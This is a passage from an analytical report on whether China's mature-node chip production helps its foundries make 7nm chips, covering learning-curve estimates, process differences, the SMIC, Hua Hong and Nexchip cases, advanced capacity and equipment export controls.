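The estimated learning rate rises when other countries' output is included because of how prices moved when China entered a market late. Taiwan and Japan started selling 90nm wafers at high prices, which then fell quickly. China started later at a much lower price, which fell only slowly. Judged by its own output alone, China seems to have learned very little as its production grew. But if other countries' output also counts, China had already benefited from Taiwan's and Japan's experience when it started, which helps explain both the low first price and the slow decline. Goldberg and colleagues call this cross-border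 learning.

A low first price could have other causes. The adjustments for wages and for lasting differences between countries account for cheap labour and steady subsidies. Poor quality is an unlikely cause, since every yield that customers reported for Chinese orders in 2005–2008 was above 75%. The team could not rule out that China subsidised the first years of production at each new node and then stopped. But other late entrants also started with low prices, so a special Chinese policy can't be the whole explanation.

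The estimate of carry-over between nodes comes from how many nodes each country's foundries offered, when they started each one and how far apart the nodes were. This evidence is less direct than the price drop at entry, but the result is reasonably clear. The weight is 0.18 with a standard error of 0.063, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.30 and excludes zero.

### What these estimates mean for an isolated foundry

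Suppose a Chinese foundry has made 1 million wafers at an advanced node and 10 million at older nodes, while foundries abroad have made 50 million at the same advanced node. These round numbers are illustrative, and the calculation ignores the constant of 1.

Without any help from abroad, the foundry's older wafers raise its experience from 1 to 2.8 (1 + 0.18 × 10). Its advanced wafers then cost about 31% less than they would without that added experience (2.8^−0.36 ≈ 0.69).

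If the foundry also learns from the foreign wafers, they add 7 to its experience (0.14 × 50). Its total experience is then 9.8 with its older wafers and would be 8.0 without them, so the older wafers lower its costs by only about 7%.

| | Experience | Cost of an advanced wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Own advanced wafers only | 1.0 | 100 |
| With older wafers | 2.8 | 69 |
| With foreign advanced wafers | 8.0 | 47 |
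| With both | 9.8 | 44 |

*Costs are relative to a foundry that has only its own advanced wafers to learn from.*

Isolation therefore makes mature-node experience more valuable to the foundry, but that experience only partly offsets the loss of foreign learning. An isolated foundry with this experience has a cost of 69, about 57% higher than the 44 it would have with foreign learning as well.

The 22% learning rate is the cost saving from doubling all three parts of experience together. If the connected foundry doubled only its own advanced output, from 1 million wafers to 2 million, its experience would rise from 9.8 to 10.8 and its cost would fall by about 3%. The same increase would raise the isolated foundry's experience from 2.8 to 3.8 and cut its cost by about 10%. A foundry that relies on its own practice gains more from each additional wafer because it starts with less experience.

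The savings shrink as mature production grows. If the isolated foundry made another 10 million mature-node wafers, its advanced wafers would cost about 16% less, roughly half the saving from the first 10 million. Making 1.8 million more advanced wafers would have the same effect. A foundry that can already make advanced chips therefore learns fastest by making more of them. Mature production matters most when something limits advanced output, such as a shortage of machines.

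China's actual position is somewhere between isolation and full access. According to Goldberg and colleagues, the most likely routes for cross-border learning are:

- equipment suppliers and chip designers that work with foundries in several countries;
- technology licences;
- joint research and foreign investment;
- the hiring of foreign engineers.

If TSMC helps ASML improve a machine, for example, ASML's other customers can benefit too. The US export controls restrict several of these routes at advanced fabs, including servicing by American engineers, but leave many open at mature fabs. Chinese engineers also keep what they learned from abroad before 2022. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2025) warned in a March talk that there was "no guarantee" of cross-country learning in a fragmented industry.

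### How reliable the estimates are

The team's figures have changed a great deal between versions. The earliest figures below come from *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), a summary written by NBER, the American research organisation that published the working paper. The next come from *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, a 2025 talk by Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues.

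| Version | Own output at the node | Own output at all nodes | With other countries' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, with data to 2015 | 3.4% | 4.7% | Large, but no figure given |
| October 2025, with data to 2019 | 10% | 12% | 44% |
| February 2026, with data to 2019 | 4.5% | 12.4% | 22.3% |

*Estimated learning rates.*

The last two versions are only four months apart and use the same survey over the same years. The October version estimates γ at −0.83 and the weight on other nodes at 0.23. With those figures, the isolated foundry's 10 million older wafers would save it 63%, twice as much as the February figures imply. The October learning rate also had a wide confidence interval, from 21% to 60%. Part of the change probably comes from a new estimate of how readily customers switch suppliers, which affects every cost the team infers from a price.

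The weight on other nodes is a little steadier. When the team counted foreign output, it was 0.23 in October and 0.18 in February. Without foreign output, it was close to zero in October and 0.17 in February. In the February version, different assumptions about how foundries compete barely change the results. By October 2026, Goldberg and colleagues had rewritten the abstract, which no longer mentioned the learning estimates.

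Even the team's description of the result has changed. One of the researchers wrote in the Taipei Times (2024) that learning depends more on the company than on the node, and that TSMC's real advantage is carrying its expertise from one technology to another. The 2026 estimates suggest otherwise, since a wafer made at the same node counts for over five times as much as one made at another node.

Even if the February figures are correct, the worked example is uncertain. The isolated foundry's saving could range from about 15% to 39% across the confidence interval for the weight on other nodes, and that range doesn't account for any error in γ.

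A more serious problem is that the formula gives every other node the same weight, however old it is, so a 180nm power chip helps with 7nm as much as a 14nm processor does. Between the start of 2021 and late 2026, SMIC had enough capacity to make more than 50 million 200mm-equivalent wafers, mostly at mature nodes if its expansion plans are a guide. By the formula, 50 million older wafers would cut the cost of a foundry's first million advanced ones by 56%, even if they all carried 180nm power chips, which is hard to believe. More likely, 0.18 is an average of stronger carry-over between neighbouring nodes and weaker carry-over between distant ones. If so, it overstates how much most of China's mature production helps and may understate the help from 28nm lines.

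The survey also identifies countries but not foundries. The team uses China as a proxy for SMIC and Taiwan as a proxy for TSMC, which is a fair approximation for Taiwan. But China's figures also include Hua Hong and could include the fabs that TSMC and UMC own there. So what looks like SMIC learning from its older nodes could partly be several companies learning from one another, or a Taiwanese company using what it learned at home.

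The sample also contains little evidence on advanced chips in China. It ends in 2019, and the prices that show cross-border learning most clearly are for nodes between 50nm and 90nm, all of which are mature today. The sample excludes memory chips, so the results can't settle Gruber's disagreement with Irwin and Klenow.

### Starting production at a new node

The foundry estimates concern the cost of chips a country already makes. They can't show whether mature-node experience helps a foundry start making 7nm chips, which the export controls are mainly meant to prevent.

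Cabral and Leiblein (2001) studied which chipmakers around the world adopted a new manufacturing process in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*. Companies with more production experience in the previous generation were more likely to adopt. Experience with older generations made no detectable difference, and neither did knowledge from other chipmakers in the region. The lack of a link with older experience is some evidence against the explanation that adopters were just better run in general, since good management should have produced that link too.

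If the same holds today, experience at 10nm or 14nm matters most for 7nm, and 28nm experience helps mainly with the step to 14nm. TSMC similarly told investors that it expected its 7nm process "to benefit greatly" from its 10nm one, in remarks that Goldberg and colleagues quote.

Foundries also rarely skip a node. Miao (2024), in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, found that more than 90% of upgrades by specialist foundries since 2003 moved up a single node. SMIC is one of the exceptions. It skipped 20nm, so 28nm was its preceding generation when it started making 14nm chips. It then went from 14nm to 7nm without making 10nm chips.

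Taiwan's UMC, like SMIC, moved from 28nm to 14nm, but it stopped 14nm production after several quarters and moved to 22nm. Both companies had 28nm experience, so that experience alone was not enough to keep a foundry making advanced chips. UMC may have stopped because 14nm was unprofitable, even though it could make the chips. SMIC's and UMC's advanced lines were also small, with at most about 5% of world capacity at those nodes, so neither case provides much evidence about making advanced chips cheaply in large numbers.

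Miao estimated from foundries' upgrade histories that a company behind the leader pays only 22% of what the leader pays for comparable research and development on a new process. The figure comes from a model, not company accounts, but it fits with the importance of foreign experience in the foundry data. If Chinese foundries could not draw on that experience, developing a new process could cost them up to four or five times as much as it would cost other foundries behind the leader. More 28nm production would be a poor substitute for experience from companies that have already solved the newer node's problems.

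How much a foundry learns also depends on what its engineers do. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yields improve because engineers work deliberately to raise them, not just because a fab makes more wafers. A fab that runs the same 40nm process for years with few engineers may therefore learn little, even if its output is enormous. The learning curve, which measures experience by the number of wafers produced, would then overstate how much the fab has learned.

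Some knowledge is also tied to the place where engineers acquired it. When companies moved a new process from development into production, part of what they had learned no longer applied. They did better if they had a dedicated development facility, if it was close to the production fab and if both used the same equipment. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 2001) similarly found that success depends on reproducing complex routines at the new site. These findings are about moving one process between buildings, which should be easier than applying the lessons of 28nm to 7nm. They suggest that a Chinese mature fab would help an advanced one most if the two were close together and used many of the same machines.

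Mature production could even slow advanced production. Hatch and Mowery found that when a fab introduced a new process, its existing processes improved more slowly because engineers left them to fix problems with the new one. In China, new mature fabs could also take engineers away from advanced production. SMIC needs experienced people to get each of these fabs running, and some of them could otherwise have been working on 7nm. The learning-curve formula leaves out this effect, since in the formula an extra mature wafer can only make advanced chips cheaper.

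## What a 28nm production line teaches about making 7nm chips

Every chip goes through the same cycle of coating, printing, etching and cleaning. A 7nm chip goes through it roughly twice as many times as a 28nm chip, and its lowest layers contain structures that a 28nm chip doesn't have. An engineer from a 28nm fab has therefore practised much of the daily work of a 7nm fab but little of what makes 7nm difficult.

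### The two processes side by side

Most of the figures below come from two articles in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, one on production times and the other titled *7nm Fab Challenges*. Both were written while foundries were still preparing for 7nm.

| | 28nm | 7nm on immersion scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor | Flat | Tall, narrow fins |
| Gate | Polysilicon, or metal on a high-k insulator | Metal on a high-k insulator, wrapped around the fin |
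| Mask layers | 40–50 | 80–85 |
| Printing | Mostly one exposure per layer | Double or quadruple patterning for the fins and lowest wiring |
| Tightest wiring, line to line | About 90nm | 32.5–40nm |
| Time in the fab | About 40 days | 80–85 days |
| Equipment for 1,000 wafers a month | About $100 million | About $160 million |

SMIC's N+3 process, the third version of its 7nm technology, shows what the right-hand column involves in practice. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown, done for the research firm SemiAnalysis, of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made with N+3.

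On N+3, the fins at the bottom of the chip repeat about every 32nm and are more than nine times as tall as they are wide. A 28nm process also etches trenches into the silicon to separate transistors, but the silicon left between the trenches is broad and flat. A thin fin can lean, break or taper, and small differences in its shape change how the transistor switches.

The gate goes on next. In older processes it is polysilicon on a film of silicon oxide. That film became so thin that current leaked through it, so chipmakers switched to a metal gate on a "high-k" insulator, which can be thicker for the same effect. TSMC made this change at 28nm. Its 7nm process used its fifth generation of high-k gates and its fourth of fins, according to WikiChip, a reference site on chip technology. A foundry with a high-k 28nm process therefore knows the main gate materials it will need at 7nm. It still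 has to learn to coat the vertical sides of a fin as evenly as the top, mostly with atomic layer deposition, a slow method that builds a film one layer of atoms at a time.

Some 28nm processes don't even teach the materials. SMIC's first one used polysilicon gates, and it added a high-k version later.

Metal contacts then connect the transistors to the wiring. To save space, N+3 puts the gate's contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC's comparable N6 process does not do. A slightly misplaced contact can short-circuit the transistor. A 28nm chip has room to put this contact to one side.

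The two processes have most in common in their wiring. N+3, China's most advanced process, has 14 wiring layers. The wires in the lowest four repeat every 32.5–44nm, so those layers need multiple patterning. In the other ten, the wires repeat every 80nm or so at the tightest, and an immersion scanner can print each layer in one exposure, as it does at 28nm. Those ten layers are fairly ordinary work for a 28nm engineer. The lowest four cause most of the trouble. They are hard to print, and their copper wires need a protective lining that can't shrink as fast as the wires do, which leaves less room for copper and raises the resistance.

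### Printing lines closer together than the scanner can

Chipmakers have two main ways to do multiple patterning. They can split a layer's pattern between two masks, and print and etch each in turn. This relies on the scanner to place the second pattern accurately between the lines of the first. The other method, self-aligned double patterning, needs only one exposure for the lines:

1. The scanner prints temporary lines at a spacing it can manage.
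2. A deposition machine coats them with a thin film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the two sides of each line.
4. Another etch removes the original lines, so two thin walls of film remain for every line printed.

Quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4 with the walls as the starting lines, which gives four lines for each original one. SMIC appears to make its fins this way, starting with a pattern that repeats every 128nm and ending with one that repeats every 32nm. Its lowest wiring layer also needs quadruple patterning, while the same layer in TSMC's N6 needs only double patterning.

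The thickness of the film now sets the distance between lines, so much of the precision has to come from deposition and etching. If the film is a nanometre too thick, every gap is wrong, and alternate gaps can come out at different widths. The fab also has to cut the continuous walls into separate pieces with further exposures, and each cut has to land on the right wall without touching its neighbours. Most layers at 28nm need one exposure and one etch, but according to Semiconductor Engineering, a quadruple-patterned layer with three sets of cuts can take about 60 operations.

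Fins are also harder to measure. An electron microscope pointed straight down can measure the width of a flat line, but not a fin's height or the slope of its sides. Fabs have to work those out from how light scatters off the wafer, and they often combine several kinds of measurement.

Feedback is also slower at 7nm. A wafer takes about a day per mask layer, so an engineer adjusting the first step of the process can test about nine successive changes a year on finished chips at 28nm, but only a little over four at 7nm. Fabs shorten some of the wait by running test wafers through only part of the process, but a fault that appears only in finished 7nm chips still takes nearly three months to show up.

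### Yield over a thousand steps

Longer processes need more reliable steps to reach the same yield. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, a 400-step process yields 67%, but a 1,000-step process yields only 37%. To get back to 67% with 1,000 steps, the fab has to cut the failure rate of each step from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,500.

These are round numbers, though the longer process is realistic, since advanced ones have 600 to 1,000 steps or more. The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how far 28nm experience can raise yield at 7nm. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 steps are familiar from 28nm and 600 are new:

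| Success rate, 400 familiar steps | Success rate, 600 new steps | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 53% |
| 100% | 99.9% | 55% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 99.94% | 67% |

Years of 28nm production could plausibly raise the success rate of each familiar step from 99.9% to 99.99%, which would increase the yield from 37% to 53%. That is a large gain for a foundry short of advanced wafers. But even perfect familiar steps would only bring the yield to 55%, and if each new step fails one time in 200, the yield is at most about 5%, however reliable the familiar steps are.

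The split overstates the value of 28nm experience, because a familiar step often has to meet a tighter tolerance at 7nm. Real failures also aren't independent or equally likely. One badly aligned exposure can ruin a whole wafer, while most cleaning steps rarely ruin anything. Still, 28nm experience should be most useful to a foundry that already has the new steps roughly under control.

### Which skills carry over

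The most transferable skills are those a fab needs whatever chip it makes, such as keeping dust and stray metal off its wafers, keeping hundreds of machines running, and moving wafers between them without long queues. Semiconductor Engineering reports that waiting between steps is the largest part of production time, so a company that schedules well at 28nm should have an advantage at 7nm. Tracing failed chips back to a faulty chamber in one machine is also much the same job at both nodes. A 7nm line has to be cleaner, though, because a particle too small to matter at 28nm can ruin a 7nm chip.

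Mature fabs also train people. A graduate who joins a 28nm line learns how to run an immersion scanner, adjust masks to correct for diffraction, and change one process step without disrupting the next. A 7nm fab would otherwise have to teach these skills while its most expensive machines sat idle.

Running a mature-node line may teach Chinese fabs less about maintaining scanners than it appears to. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), whose pseudonymous author describes a 30-year career in lithography, estimates that China has about 350 advanced immersion scanners in operation. It says that ASML services them under contract and that the machines produce a stream of data the fabs can't see. On this account, a mature fab learns to operate its scanners well, but much of the knowledge of how to repair and improve them stays with ASML. *Lithography War* argues against a ban on servicing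 these machines, and its argument is stronger if ASML's knowledge is hard to replace. But chipmakers commonly leave this kind of work to the supplier, so the basic point is believable.

Experience with etching, deposition and alignment carries over in part, because the machines, physics and software are often similar. But a 7nm process tolerates less error, and errors in one step combine differently with errors in the next. An engineer who can etch a 28nm contact has a good start on etching a 7nm one, but probably couldn't set up the 7nm step alone.

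A foundry can learn some skills only by making fins and patterning them in several passes. These include keeping the fins upright and identical, controlling the film that sets their spacing, placing the cuts, and measuring the results. Running a 14nm process gives a foundry experience with fins and some of the patterning, which fits the statistical finding that experience at the preceding node matters most.

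### Power chips and display drivers teach much less

Much mature-node production is very different from 28nm logic. Power-management chips, display drivers and fingerprint sensors mostly come from 200mm fabs running 90nm to 130nm processes, according to TrendForce's *China Strives to Break Through U.S. Restrictions in Mature Processes* (2023). Many of those fabs bought their equipment second-hand.

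A 130nm power chip doesn't need a high-k gate, and even its tightest lines are far enough apart to print with older, dry scanners instead of immersion scanners. Its engineers have other difficult skills, such as building a transistor that survives 40 volts or putting power and control circuits on one piece of silicon, but making a 7nm processor hardly requires them. Mostly, the general discipline of running a fab carries over, and even that carries over less if the wafers are a different size and the factory is less automated.

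On technical grounds, only the part of China's expansion at roughly 40nm and below can teach much about making 7nm chips. The type of chip a foundry makes doesn't always indicate which process it uses. For example, foundries make some display drivers at 40nm and 28nm, which gives them practice with immersion scanners.

### How SMIC reached 7nm

Foreign knowledge was important at SMIC well before the company made any advanced chips. Richard Chang, a Taiwanese-American engineer who had worked at Texas Instruments, founded SMIC in 2000 and hired heavily from Taiwan's foundries. TSMC sued SMIC twice over trade secrets, and SMIC settled in 2005 and 2009. SMIC licensed a 45nm process from IBM in 2007, and in 2015 it set up a company to develop 14nm with Huawei, the American chip designer Qualcomm and Imec, a Belgian research institute.

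| Date | SMIC's progress |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Starts volume production at 28nm |
| October 2017 | Hires Liang Mong-song as co-chief executive |
| Late 2019 | Starts volume production at 14nm |
| By mid-2022 | Ships its first 7nm chips (N+1) |
| 2023 | Makes Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor on N+2 |
| Late 2025 | Makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 on N+3 |

Liang Mong-song was a senior researcher at TSMC and then worked on Samsung's 14nm process. Two years after he joined SMIC, it was selling 14nm chips. In a resignation letter that leaked in December 2020, he wrote that he and a team of more than 2,000 engineers had gone from 28nm to 7nm in about three years, work that would normally take a decade or more. He added that 7nm development was finished and trial production could start in April 2021. He had reason to exaggerate, since he was protesting SMIC's appointment of another TSMC veteran as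 vice-chairman, and he ultimately stayed at the company. But later teardowns bear out his main claim, and SMIC was shipping 7nm chips within about a year and a half of the letter.

SMIC had little 28nm production to learn from. Its 28nm chips brought in only around a tenth of its sales at their peak in 2017, and less in the two years before it started making 14nm chips. If production volume at 28nm were what mattered, SMIC should have been slow to move to more advanced chips. An experienced leader with a large development team seems a better explanation for its progress.

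SMIC's older fabs are still relevant. One recruit can know which approach to fins will work, but 2,000 engineers have to carry it out, and many of them probably learned their trade on SMIC's older lines. SMIC also had immersion scanners and people who could run them. Having these engineers and machines may have helped recruitment work as well as it did.

China's recent mature-node boom came too late to explain how SMIC learned to make 7nm chips, though the company's earlier 28nm production may have helped. SMIC was already shipping 7nm chips in mid-2022, when the four big mature-node sites it had announced since 2020 had barely started production. It has added more than a third of its present capacity since the end of that year.

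The boom could still have helped with N+2 and N+3, which came later, but the teardown shows little evidence that it did. N+3's lowest wires are 19% closer together than N+2's, and its gates are 9.5% closer. These gains come from more aggressive multiple patterning and from carefully designing the process and the chip together, neither of which SMIC could have practised on its 28nm lines. The new fabs might have helped by training more staff, but a cross-section of a chip can't show that.

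### UMC and GlobalFoundries stopped trying

Taiwan's UMC and the American company GlobalFoundries had large mature-node businesses and years of 28nm production, but both gave up on 7nm in August 2018.

UMC had reached 14nm the year before. According to TrendForce, it was the first foundry to announce that it was leaving advanced research, and it has since concentrated on returns from processes at 28nm and above. GlobalFoundries got much further. After struggling with its own 14nm process, it licensed Samsung's in 2014, and the next year it took over IBM's chip business along with many experienced engineers. By late 2017 it had presented a 7nm process for immersion scanners, with quadruple-patterned fins, double-patterned wiring and 2.8 times the logic density of its 14nm process. It cancelled the process before volume production because it didn't expect enough sales to cover the cost.

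These two cases show that a big mature business doesn't push a company towards advanced chips, and that it can even make giving up on them more attractive, because the company has profits to fall back on. The cases offer little evidence on whether skills transfer, because GlobalFoundries apparently could have made 7nm chips and chose not to.

China's government wants advanced chips whether or not they are profitable, and Chinese foundries' customers can't simply go to TSMC. So if experience with mature nodes gives a foundry the ability to make 7nm chips but no commercial reason to, SMIC would continue to 7nm while UMC and GlobalFoundries would stop short of it.

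### Hua Hong's 28nm fab turns to 7nm

A better test of spillover is under way in Shanghai. Reuters' *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026) reported in March that Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, was preparing a 7nm process at its Fab 6. The most advanced chips the fab made were 22nm, and research on the new process had begun only in 2025. Huali planned to be able to process a few thousand 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. The AI chip designer Biren, which lost access to TSMC after the US blacklisted it in 2023, was already using the line for prototypes.

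If Huali keeps to this schedule, it will have gone from 22nm to 7nm in about two years without selling any 14nm chips. No foundry appears to have done that before, and it would look like strong evidence that 28nm experience is enough to make 7nm chips.

But Huali has had a lot of help. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Huali because the government told it to. Reuters' sources say that Huawei and SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei backs, are also working with Huali. Reuters could not establish how Huali had developed the process or how efficient it was. If Huali has SMIC's recipes and Huawei's engineers, its speed is mainly evidence of how quickly Chinese companies can pass advanced knowledge to one another.

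Fab 6's experience probably still matters, because a licence may state the thickness of a film, but Huali's own staff have to keep its machines producing that thickness every day. Preparing more fabs to run an existing 7nm process is a more modest role for mature production than teaching them to develop one. It could still be important, since China would then depend less on a single company.

Huawei's own fabs could help separate the two effects. Huawei is building several, according to SemiAnalysis, and is working with SMIC on the technology. If new fabs without a mature-node business reach good 7nm yields as quickly as Fab 6, then Fab 6's years at 28nm didn't help it much with 7nm. If Fab 6 is clearly faster, that would suggest the experience did help, provided that both had similar machines and support.

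The fab's older business has not reassured the US government. In April 2026, the Commerce Department told several American suppliers to stop some shipments to Fab 6 and to another Hua Hong site, 8a, which was probably still under construction, according to The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*. The article also reports that Huawei plans to move some of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong.

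The rest of Hua Hong, which makes most of the group's mature wafers, isn't trying to make advanced chips. Chen (2026), in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*, reports that the group's listed company bought 97.5% of Huali Microelectronics in September. The purchase appears to cover only Fab 5, which makes 40nm and 55nm chips, and to leave Fab 6 with the parent group. The listed company's chairman, Bai Peng, is another recruit with advanced experience and spent most of his career at Intel, but his published targets are all for specialised mature chips. By 2030 he wants 50% of the foundry market for one type of flash memory, 35% for image sensors, 30% for flash built into other chips and 20% for BCD power chips, according to 东方财富网's *华虹宏力白鹏：推进eFlash、SPI NOR、BCD、CIS工艺形成压倒性优势* (2026).

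### Nexchip reaches 28nm

Nexchip began by making display drivers on older processes, and its range now runs from 150nm to 28nm. On 11 March 2026 it announced that it had completed its 28nm logic platform, more than ten years after the company was founded and about 11 years after SMIC started making 28nm chips. TrendForce reports that Nexchip plans a new fab for 55,000 wafers a month at 40nm and 28nm.

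Nexchip's progress from large, simple chips to a process that needs immersion scanners is fair evidence that experience carries over within the mature range. But finishing development comes before volume production, and the company still has no fin transistors. Its progress also shows how long it can take a foundry to advance mostly through its ordinary business. If Nexchip announced a 14nm process of its own in the next few years, without a licence from SMIC, that would be much better evidence of spillover than anything Hua Hong has done so far.

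### Chinese 7nm output in 2026

SMIC was still the only Chinese foundry with 7nm chips in volume production in the summer of 2026. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated its capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%* (2025) cited a report of faster growth, in which SMIC would double its 7nm capacity in 2026. SMIC publishes no figure for its 7nm capacity, so both are outsiders' guesses. A capacity of 60,000 wafers a month would be about 12% of SMIC's total, after converting the 300mm wafers to 200mm equivalents.

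Demand is well ahead of this. In July 2026, Liang and Li wrote in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's manufacturing capacity was a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them. Huawei takes 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity this year and Cambricon, another AI chip designer, takes 11%, according to 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*. The other 13 AI chip companies have to share the rest with everyone else who needs advanced wafers.

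A new US rule made the queue longer in November. Until then, TSMC and other foreign foundries could make chips at 16nm and below for mainland Chinese designers without a licence if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that each chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule ended that exemption (经济观察报, 2026, *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？*). It affects chips for phones, cars and optical networks as well as AI. Designers can still use foreign foundries if the US government has classified their chip as uncontrolled, but many will look for a production line at home.

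Some of those orders would be for 14nm and 16nm chips. Filling them could give Chinese foundries more practice at the node where transistors begin to have fins, which would probably help them make 7nm chips more than producing the same number of 28nm wafers would. In the short run, though, 14nm and 7nm wafers may compete for the same machines and engineers.

Yields appear to be poor, although nobody outside SMIC has reliable figures. Analysts told Reuters that they remained weak at 7nm. 3DTested, a hardware site, quotes a TechInsights analyst who expects "significant yield challenges" on SMIC's N+3 process because its wires are so close together. Huawei's chip designs also suggest poor yields. Its 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C, had two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. The Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, has two pieces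 of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI, a research group, thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller size, because a larger piece is more likely to contain a fatal defect. In the simplest model, with defects scattered at random, a process with a 50% yield on the smaller pieces would have a yield of only about 32% on the larger ones.

SMIC's chips have still improved. Its N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6. SMIC reached that density about five years after TSMC started volume production of N6 in 2020, and it needs more complicated patterning to do so. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that N+3 falls well short of commercial 5nm processes.

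Advanced output is set to grow further. Tom's Hardware's *US stops exports of tools to China's number two chip maker* describes Huali's line as part of a government push to raise advanced output fivefold within a couple of years, and TrendForce also reports official pressure on the main foundries. Mature and advanced capacity have grown together, but that doesn't show that the mature fabs contributed to the advanced growth. Public money, Huawei's orders and imported machines could each have made both grow, even if engineers at 28nm fabs had learned nothing useful for making 7nm chips.

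The shortage doesn't prove that spillover is weak either. SMIC has far more mature capacity than advanced capacity and still can't meet demand at 7nm, so it clearly can't turn one into the other at will. Its 28nm staff may lack the skills, it may lack the right machines, or its 28nm lines may be full of profitable orders. SMIC's statements about tight AI supply are also ambiguous. *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Pan and Baptista, 2026) reports that the company expects the shortage to last at least another year, but according to Ma, the AI-related chips behind its record third quarter included power, memory and controller chips.

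Better evidence would have to come from inside the fabs. The most useful would be 7nm yields at SMIC and Huali after the same number of wafers, along with their engineers' work histories. If engineers from 28nm lines solved 7nm problems nearly as fast as those from 14nm lines, mature production would prepare engineers for 7nm work much better than the process comparison suggests. From what outsiders can see, mature production looks more like a source of trained staff and working fabs for a 7nm process that SMIC developed mainly by other means.

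## Equipment bought for mature fabs that can also make advanced chips

Many machines on a 28nm line can process 7nm wafers after adjustment and a round of trials. China can legally import many of these machines for mature fabs, so its mature-node expansion may also be adding to the equipment it has for advanced chips. Engineers trained at 28nm still have to learn new skills before they can make 7nm chips.

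### Machines that work at both nodes

Immersion scanners are the most important machines that can make both mature-node and advanced chips. They include the NXT:1980i, which ASML could still sell to China's mature fabs. Dry scanners can print only the coarser layers of either type of chip, and EUV scanners are practical only for advanced chips.

A 7nm wafer takes much more scanner time than a 28nm one. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a 7nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and a dozen or so of its layers need two to four exposures each on an immersion scanner. That suggests around 100 passes per wafer, compared with about 45 at 28nm. Scanners that print 40,000 28nm wafers a month could therefore print roughly 18,000 7nm wafers.

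Most etching and deposition machines also work at both 28nm and 7nm. They are vacuum chambers in which gases or plasma remove or add material, and the fab's recipe sets how much. A fab may have to fit better parts or buy a newer model to run a 7nm recipe. A few machines, such as those that fill tiny contacts with cobalt, have little use on a 28nm logic line. Multiple patterning requires many etching and deposition steps, so a 28nm fab that switched to 7nm might run short of these machines before it ran short of scanners.

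Inspection machines bought for mature fabs can also be used on advanced chips, though less fully. They can check the upper wiring of a 7nm chip, but they may miss the smallest harmful particles and be unable to measure the transistor fins.

American rules roughly follow this division. The country-wide list covers more than three dozen types of equipment that only advanced production needs. The rules restrict machines that work at any node only when they are going to advanced fabs or certain named companies.

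### How a mature fab's machines can add advanced capacity

Suppose a company has 30 immersion scanners in an old fab, all printing 28nm wafers, and legally buys 30 more for a new 28nm fab. It would generally need a licence to move the new scanners to an advanced line. But the new fab could take over the old fab's 28nm orders, which would free the original 30 scanners for 7nm. The company would then have gained advanced capacity even though the new scanners made only mature chips, as it had promised.

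A company can also switch an existing fab to advanced chips, as Hua Hong has been preparing to do at Fab 6. The near-ban on American parts and servicing then applies to it, but the fab keeps the equipment it already has.

With either route, the company gives up more than two 28nm wafers for each 7nm wafer it gains, at a time when mature fabs are full and prices are rising. A private company might not find that worthwhile, but a Chinese foundry under government pressure to make AI chips might.

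### What the House Select Committee found

The most detailed public evidence on these purchases comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which published the results of an 11-month investigation in October 2025. The five largest toolmakers gave the committee sales data for their 2022 to 2024 financial years and part of 2025. It also used Chinese corporate records and public sources. The committee did not look for illegal sales and assumed the companies' figures were accurate.

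The toolmakers' revenue from China was $38 billion in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of their total revenue rose from about 25% to 39%. These figures include servicing as well as new machines, and the companies' financial years differ slightly.

China's share of ASML's sales rose even faster:

| Share of ASML's machines sold to China | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
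| Dry scanners | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

*Shares are by number of machines. By revenue, China's share of ASML's sales in 2024 was 36%, because EUV scanners cost far more and go elsewhere.*

Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while export restrictions cut orders for the more accurate NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i to zero. Chinese fabs therefore probably ordered some of the 1980i machines in place of better ones they could no longer buy.

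Restricting companies by name has limited effect because many buy equipment before they are listed. In 2024 the five toolmakers sold about $5 billion of equipment to companies that were on a US restricted list at the time, which was only 13% of their revenue from China. But many of their other customers were added to a list soon afterwards. Companies that were on a list by February 2025 had provided 45% of the China revenue of four of the five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024.

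Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition machines, is the committee's main example. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all companies listed by early 2025 rose by $2 billion, to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that new companies were standing in for restricted ones. The figures could also reflect ordinary growth at new fabs that the government listed later.

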